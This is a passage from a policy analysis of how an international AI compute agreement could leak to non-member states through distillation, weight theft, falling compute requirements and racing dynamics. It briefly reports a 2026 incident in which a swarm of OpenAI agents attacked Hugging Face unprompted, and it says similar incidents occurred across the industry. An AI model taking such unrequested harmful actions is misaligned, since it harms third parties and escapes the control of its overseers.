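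Most of the leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese. If China joined an agreement, developers in the remaining states could still download existing models, but they would probably be much further behind in building new ones.

### Copied methods, borrowed answers and stolen weights

Developers can copy a method even when its inventors publish little about it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Just knowing that an approach works helps other developers decide where to put their effort.

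A developer can also train its own model on answers from a competitor's stronger model, collected by asking it a large number of questions. This practice is often called distillation, and it requires only an account, not the stronger model's weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

Distillation requires only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

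Smaller models learn less from training on a larger model's answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Developers still have to train a model on problems by trial and error if they want it to reason well in many settings.

Theft would give a non-member the model. The weights of the largest open models total about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so a closed model of similar size would fit on a portable drive. The thief would not need chips for training, so chip inspectors would have no training run to find. An agreement could make theft more attractive, because the models members' companies already had might remain the world's best for years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore treat the security of model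 weights and secret training methods as an important area for governments, alongside control of computing power.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Its speed determines how long a chip shortage can hold a developer back. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early estimate, finding that matching AlexNet, a leading image recognition system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a fall by a factor of 1.7 a year.

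Estimates for language models are higher, and they differ widely because researchers have measured different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used a dataset of 230 models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The gain from better methods was about 20,000-fold over nine years, or a factor of about 3 per year. This covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

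**About 6 times a year.** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then fitted this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability is therefore:

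e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only three families of models. Two families give central estimates of 4 and 5 times a year, but the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives 16, and a weighted average gives 60. Unlike the estimate of 3, this one includes the later stages of training. The post forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

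The MIRI estimate is the most relevant to a non-member, since it measures how much compute a developer needs to match a capability that someone else has already reached. But it probably also counts some progress borrowed from stronger models. If a developer trains on a stronger model's answers, its own training compute looks very low because the calculation leaves out the compute spent on the stronger model. Such a developer might progress much more slowly if the stronger models stopped improving.

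The consequence for a treaty follows from a simple formula:

years = log(compute needed now ÷ compute allowed) ÷ log(yearly factor)

For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, it gives:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

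The two columns use the upper and lower limits in MIRI's draft. If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that now needs a hundred times the upper limit would become legal to train in about two and a half years. About two and a half years after that, it would fall below the lower limit, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

Some capable models are already close to the 10^24 FLOP limit. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out six months earlier. If the compute needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer using the best available methods could train one within the limit by about March 2027. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, this has been possible since September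 2026.

### How much of this progress needs large experiments

These projections assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under an agreement. If better methods come only from experiments on huge clusters, stopping those experiments would slow progress everywhere, including in non-member states.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with at most eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was one of the improvements that required the least computation. The experiments its inventors reported took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could now perform in little more than a day at 40%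 utilisation.

This suggests that non-members have more than enough chips for useful research, but it probably understates how many they would need. Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, which leave out most failed attempts and often later tests at larger scale. He also had no data on methods that closed developers keep secret. The compute used in the published experiments has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's limit for a single training run.

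Spending by AI companies suggests the opposite. Epoch AI finds that they use most of their compute for experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu, which have far less compute than their American competitors, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Many of the most important advances of recent years, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute.

Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Part of the measured progress therefore came from developers using more compute, and a developer limited to small runs would gain less from the same ideas. Ho and colleagues did not have enough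 data to test for this effect, so their estimate of 6 times a year may not apply equally to small and large runs.

Members' restrictions would probably slow algorithmic progress in non-member states but not stop it. Small experiments can produce important ideas, and even by cautious estimates, non-members have enough chips to test many of those ideas at a larger scale.

### When leakage could be negative

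Much of what non-members copy comes from companies in states that might join an agreement. If those companies stopped training larger models, publishing methods and releasing weights, developers elsewhere might have weaker models than they would without the agreement. Leakage, measured by capability, would then be negative. It would be negative because members withheld useful methods, whereas negative leakage in climate policy comes from cleaner methods spreading to non-members.

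Leakage can be negative by this measure even when training compute moves abroad. In the example at the start, an agreement raises non-members' training compute from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 operations a year. Suppose non-members would have become 3 times as efficient each year by copying members, but become only 2 times as efficient each year on their own. After two years their methods are 4 times as good as at the start, instead of 9 times. Because they have three times the compute, they are still ahead of where they would have been, by 12 to 9. After three years they are behind, by 24 to 27, although the leakage rate in FLOP is still 20%.

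Nobody knows how large the difference in efficiency would be, because frontier developers have never stopped while others continued. The best evidence that it would be large is how often followers rely on leaders. In Barnett's study, 12 of the 17 improvements he catalogued in DeepSeek-V3 came from outside DeepSeek, and this may be an undercount because developers tend to cite their own work more readily than other people's. Epoch's examples of copied breakthroughs also suggest that open-weight developers stay close to the frontier partly because others have shown them which direction to take.

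But DeepSeek did develop the other five, and companies with less compute have reason to look for cheaper methods. Epoch notes that the leading companies also copy ideas from open models. Members also cannot withdraw what they have already published or released, and their researchers might take unpublished methods abroad.

The effect would therefore take time to appear. Non-members could spend the first months catching up with existing models, partly by training on the answers of any closed model that members still let foreigners use. They would have to find further improvements themselves only once they had caught up.

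Leakage would also depend on which states joined. If the United States and China both did, the remaining states would lose most of their sources of new methods and open-weight models, so negative leakage is plausible after the first year or two. If China stayed out, its companies would lose access to new American work but keep a large research community of their own. If the United States stayed out, developers elsewhere could continue copying American companies.

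MIRI's draft would stop much of the spread of models and methods because it restricts research and its publication. Belfield's scheme would let non-members keep learning from the supervised training runs unless it also limited publication and releases. Withholding weights would also hinder members' safety research, some of which requires access to weights, according to AISI.

### Why a fixed threshold would not last

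A limit in FLOP weakens every year that methods improve. To keep the most capable legal model from getting better, members would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP after one year to about 3.3 × 10^23 if methods became 3 times as efficient in that year, or to about 1.7 × 10^23 if they became 6 times as efficient.

Scher and colleagues allow for this by letting the coalition change the thresholds after their agreement takes effect. But each reduction would need political support and would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the rules. A treaty could instead lower the thresholds on a schedule unless members voted to keep them unchanged. Members would still need good tests of capability to know whether the schedule was too fast or too slow.

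Lower limits are also harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring has to grow over time, or be large from the start. Computing power also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor of about 3.9. The chips for a 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $3 billion at the prices used earlier. After 4.2 years, the chips for an equally capable model would cost about $10 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

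Barnett therefore argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If methods kept improving until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, controlling compute would no longer work. But members can restrict research only within their own jurisdictions, so some of the improvement would continue elsewhere.

Controls on chip exports become less effective in the same way. If the computation needed to train a model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that now takes 320,000 H100s for 90 days would take about 36,000 for the same period after two years. That is less than 2% of the chips that might remain outside an agreement between the United States, China and all the main suppliers.

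## Whether a partial agreement could be worse than none

The leakage rate measures how much restricted work appears in non-member states, but developers there may do that work more or less safely than members would have. Relative hazard is the danger of a unit of development outside the agreement divided by the danger of the same unit inside it. If a training run in a non-member state is three times as likely to cause a disaster as the same run in a member state, the relative hazard is 3.

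### When leakage outweighs the reduction

Let R be the amount of training that members give up, L the leakage rate and h the relative hazard, and count the danger of one unit of members' training as 1. The members' restraint removes R units of danger. Leakage adds L × R units of training, each with a danger of h:

change in danger = (L × R × h) − R = R × (L × h − 1)

The agreement raises total danger when L × h is greater than 1. With a leakage rate of 20% and a relative hazard of 3, L × h is 0.6, so leakage brings back 60% of the danger that members removed, and the agreement is still an improvement. With a leakage rate of 40% and the same relative hazard, L × h is 1.2, and the world is more dangerous than without the agreement. At 27%, the average in models of carbon leakage, developers outside the agreement would have to be 3.7 times as dangerous as those inside to cancel the benefit.

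The formula assumes that the agreement doesn't change how carefully non-members do the work they would have done anyway. In the example at the start, members cancel ten runs while non-members go from one run to three. If h stays at 3, total danger falls from 13 to 9. But if the agreement made non-members more careless on all their runs, and h rose above 4.3, total danger would increase even though only 20% of the training had leaked. If they became more careful and h fell to 2, total danger would fall to 6.

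Nobody has measured h. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points to evidence that Chinese companies rush to release their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best ones internal for months. But in the worst known incident of 2026, a swarm of agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs.

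The value of h also depends on which danger someone fears. Barnett and Scher expect uncontrolled superintelligence to be catastrophic by default. On that view, h is close to 1 for the most serious danger, because even a careful company would fail to control it. An agreement could then do harm only if leakage exceeded 100%. Someone who mainly fears that an authoritarian government will have the best AI would put h far higher.

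### How leakage could exceed 100%

One well-known economic model of climate policy produces leakage above 100%, which means the policy increases the world's emissions. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, simulated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required industrialised countries to start cutting emissions before the rest of the world. His leakage rates range from 25% to 130%, depending on the assumptions, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review by the UN's panel of climate scientists.

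In Babiker's model, a few large companies dominate each energy-intensive industry and react to each other's decisions. Their average costs fall as they produce more. The IPCC attributes his high estimates mainly to these features and to the assumption that a product is the same wherever it comes from.

Suppose a carbon price makes European steel slightly more expensive than foreign steel. Because the steel is identical, customers switch. The European mill sells less, so its average cost rises, while the foreign mill's falls. The price gap widens and more customers switch. If foreign mills also burn more coal, emissions abroad can grow by more than they fell in Europe. If, for example, production moves from a mill that emits 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide to one that emits 195 tonnes for the same output, the leakage rate is 130%.

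Most trade models instead use the Armington assumption (Balistreri, Böhringer and Rutherford, 2018, *Carbon policy and the structure of global trade*). Under this assumption, buyers treat German and Chinese steel as somewhat different products, so a small price gap makes only some of them switch. Two studies of the Kyoto Protocol that used such models found leakage of about 11%, with ranges of 5–15% and 6–17%.

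The IPCC gives practical reasons to doubt the higher figures. The industries that could move produce only 15–20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions, and governments have usually protected them. Transport costs, differences between products and incomplete information also favour local producers.

Frontier AI fits Babiker's assumptions better than steel does. A few companies dominate it, and they spend heavily on training before the first sale, so their average cost falls with each new customer. Delivery costs almost nothing, and many customers can switch models in a day. The usual reasons for expecting low leakage are therefore weaker. But an AI developer outside the agreement can't expand as easily as a foreign steelmaker, because it needs chips that a few suppliers control. This makes leakage above 100% most plausible if those suppliers also stay outside the agreement.

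A high leakage rate, measured in FLOP, could also result from waste. If a developer in a non-member state has worse methods and needs twice as many operations to produce the same model, L doubles but each operation is half as dangerous, so L × h stays the same. Anyone estimating L and h separately has to use the same unit for both.

### When the lag matters more than the volume

Multiplying L by h makes sense if every training run adds a separate risk, as every tonne of carbon dioxide adds some warming. Criminal misuse of many ordinary models might work this way. But if the main danger is the first system that nobody can control, or the first government to gain a decisive military advantage, a single run could cause the harm, even with a leakage rate of 1%. The risk then depends on who reaches that capability first, and when.

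The time a rival needs to draw level depends on how far behind it is and how fast each side moves:

time to draw level = lag ÷ (rival's speed − members' speed)

Speeds are fractions of the normal pace, and the rival's lag is measured in months of progress at that pace. Suppose members stop completely and the rival is eight months behind. It catches up in eight months at normal speed, or in sixteen if losing members' chips and models halves its speed.

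| Members' speed | Rival at full speed | Rival at three-quarters speed | Rival at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| Quarter speed | 11 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| Half speed | 16 months | 32 months | Never |

A rival that catches up with the members still has to make further progress to reach a dangerous capability. Suppose the members would have reached one in twelve months without an agreement, and the rival will take twenty months at full speed or forty at half speed. In both cases the agreement delays the dangerous system, but the rival builds it instead of a member. Whether that is better than having no agreement depends on how much less careful the rival is and on what people do with the extra time.

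Half speed is plausible for a rival that loses most of its supplies, but the evidence is thin. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers 6–7 months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13–14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The estimate relies partly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American companies' sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies close half of that gap through distillation.

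Those figures measure a gap rather than the speed of development. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) addresses speed more directly, but it relies on one anonymous person's estimate about one company, Moonshot. That person, who is familiar with Moonshot's operations, said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

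Losing half its chips would not by itself halve a country's pace of AI development. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If China lost both, it would keep a little over half of its computing power. But if methods become 3 times as efficient each year, about eight months of improvement would make up for halving the computing power, and this delay would happen only once. To slow a rival for years, members would have to stop its stock of chips from growing or deprive it of new methods. If its methods became 2 times as efficient each year instead of 3, its progress from better methods would run at 63% of the earlier pace.

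A rival might also move faster at first, while copying existing work, so the sixteen months are not a forecast.

ChinaTalk concludes that slowing American AI would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Its reasoning applies to limits on computing power or on using AI to automate AI research, but not to a halt that lasts for years. In the first row of the table, every rival eventually catches up.

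### The argument that restraint helps less careful developers

Many American politicians and researchers think the United States must not lose any of its lead in AI. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the country accepts limits, others will use them to "either catch up or potentially even race ahead". They expect authoritarian governments to stay out or cheat. They also doubt that inspectors could check compliance, because companies and governments would not give them deep access to models, data and code.

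McBride and Thierer think AI is unlikely to create new biological or nuclear threats, so they see little danger in American development and a great deal in Chinese dominance. Their view implies a very large h in the formula, so that almost any leakage would make an agreement harmful. Much of their disagreement with treaty supporters is therefore about how dangerous members' own work is, which better data on leakage could not settle.

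The same reasoning is common in the US government. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

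Dario Amodei's version is harder to dismiss because he does want companies to slow down. He warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead (quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). In a second essay, from November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

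His company, Anthropic, had already applied this reasoning to itself. It used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company has a strong case against pausing alone. Its competitors already have chips, staff and customers in the same country, so most of the work it gave up might go to them. If it also believes it is more careful than they are, L × h can easily exceed 1. But every company can believe this about itself, and they cannot all be right. An agreement between states would remove much of the problem by binding the competitors too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps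 to pace AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI both seem more willing to slow down together than alone.

Advocates of keeping the lead rarely say how large a lead would be enough. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Without a number, the argument could rule out restraint however far behind China was.

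### What models of racing predict about safety

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. In it, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 − s.

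In the model, the teams differ in enmity (e), which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a safe system as to build one itself. At 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead. It would rather let the leader win if that is worth more to it, and it values a win by the leader at (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore raise its safety only up to this point:

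winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80%, while halving the enmity instead lowers it to 20%.

This supports part of the case against restraint, because if members let a rival come close and then resumed racing, the race would be more dangerous than before. But it also suggests a problem with cutting off the rival's chips, which increases the members' lead but may also increase enmity. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. If the lead and the enmity both doubled, the winner's safety would not change.

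In the model, some team always wins, and it makes no difference whether this takes one year or ten, so delay does not count as a benefit of an agreement. The model also does not cover teams that leave the race. If all the members stopped, the lead that mattered would be that of the best outside developer over the second best.

Newer models differ on whether a large shared danger would stop countries from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that it would not, because each side expects to suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the choice between racing and waiting, which depends instead on the fear of coming second. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms race forever if the risk is low but do not race if it is high.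 Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so inspecting non-members' data centres might help even if the non-members accepted no limits.

People who played a simplified AI race in an experiment behaved roughly as these models would suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Export controls could therefore slow non-members but make them more reckless, lowering L and raising h. Participants in a game have much less to lose than a government, though, so the experiment gives little idea of how large the effect would be.

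### Replies to the argument

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race too. If so, members' restraint might slow a rival more than the loss of chips would. This argument is more convincing before negotiations than after them, because a state that has refused to join has already passed up one chance to reciprocate.

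Restraint also gives researchers time. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" of work on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. The sixteen months in the example fall within that range. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would have the United States pause at once and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

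Safety research reduces the danger only if the developer that first builds a dangerous system uses it. Members that expect a non-member to catch up should therefore publish their safety findings, while keeping secret their methods for building more capable models. Publishing would lower h, but some findings might also improve the non-member's models.

Controlling the supply of chips addresses both leakage and lag, because it limits how much training can move and how fast a rival can advance. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would deny non-members AI chips and the means to make them. Amodei also favours restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against theft and distillation. Early signs suggest that such measures work. After the United States tightened its rules on rented chips and its companies began to block distillation, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s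 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag might grow from 3–6 months to about nine.

A mild agreement would risk much less of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete safety rules under discussion would cost American companies perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate applies to a scheme like Belfield's but not to a ban.

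### Exit terms

Members could also agree in advance to lift their limits if an outsider comes too close. Lennart Finke's July 2026 paper recommends an agreement that ends after five years unless members have by then accepted conditions for relaxing the limits or agree to extend it by two years. Until then, a member could withdraw only because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a non-member that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no such state existed.

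States have left arms control treaties because of outsiders before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When the United States withdrew in 2002, President Bush said the treaty hindered protection against "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", a threat from outside the treaty.

Finke's four months' notice is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, but it could still be too long if the rival is close. Suppose again that the rival is eight months behind and that members have stopped. A member that wants to finish a new model before the rival draws level has to serve out its notice and then complete a training run, which takes about three months. The table gives the latest point at which it could give notice:

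| Notice period | Rival at full speed | Rival at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke) | After 1 month | After 9 months |
| 12 months (MIRI's draft) | Already too late on the first day | After 1 month |

If the rival has lost its supplies, members have time under Finke's clause to see what the rival does before they decide whether to leave. If it hasn't, they would have to start leaving almost as soon as they had joined. Finke assumes an easier case, in which China and all the NATO members have signed and the remaining states are much further behind.

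Waiting until the last moment would also bring members back into the race with almost no lead, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Finke describes a way for members to return more gradually, by raising the limit on training compute in steps. These steps depend mainly on progress in safety, but a treaty could also allow one when a non-member passed a set level of capability. Members would keep their lead, but their pace would then depend on the non-member's progress.

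Any such trigger gives companies that dislike the limits a reason to exaggerate what non-members can do, so the measurements would have to come from people who gain nothing if the agreement collapses.

### The three memberships

The earlier estimates of chips outside the agreement allow a rough test of each membership. If members would otherwise have used a tenth of their installed chips for the restricted training, and non-members respond by moving an extra tenth of theirs into it, the leakage rate is the number of chips outside the agreement divided by the number inside.

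| Members | Leakage rate | Danger rises if h is above | Time for the nearest outsider to draw level if members stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and allies, without China | 25% | 4 | 6–7 months at full speed, about 13 at half speed |
| US and China, if the US rule on foreign-made chips holds | 22% | 4.6 | About 2 years at full speed, 4 at half speed |
| US, China and all main suppliers | 4% | 24 | At least as long |

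The two years come from Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how soon the next developer would catch up with the United States and China.

**The US and allies, without China.** By volume, this agreement is an improvement unless Chinese development is more than four times as dangerous as members' own. But the chip estimates are rough, and if leakage were three times as high, the agreement would be harmful even if Chinese development were only 1.3 times as dangerous. China's short lag is a more serious problem, because China would catch up within about a year at most if members halted completely. Members could justify a slowdown that used up only part of their lead. A halt of several years would be a bet that Chinese developers are no more dangerous than American ones, or that China would join in the meantime.

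**The US and China.** The result depends on whether the chip suppliers cooperate. If the American rule failed and members stopped buying chips, sellers would have chips left over in 2027. Non-members would need only about 5% of these, or 3 million H100-equivalents, to push the leakage rate to 100% if they used them all for restricted training. They could probably find enough electricity to run them. Even then, new developers would need time to build teams and learn how to use the chips, so the agreement might still gain a year or two.

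An agreement among **the US, China and all the main suppliers** passes both tests under a wide range of assumptions. Even if the leakage rate tripled, the break-even relative hazard would still be 8. If a small host state put half of its chips into one project instead of a tenth, leakage would be about 21% and the break-even value nearly 5. The nearest outsider would be years behind, with few new chips and no frontier developers left to copy. Better methods are the main threat to this result, because they would eventually force members to bring in the remaining hosts or lower their limits.
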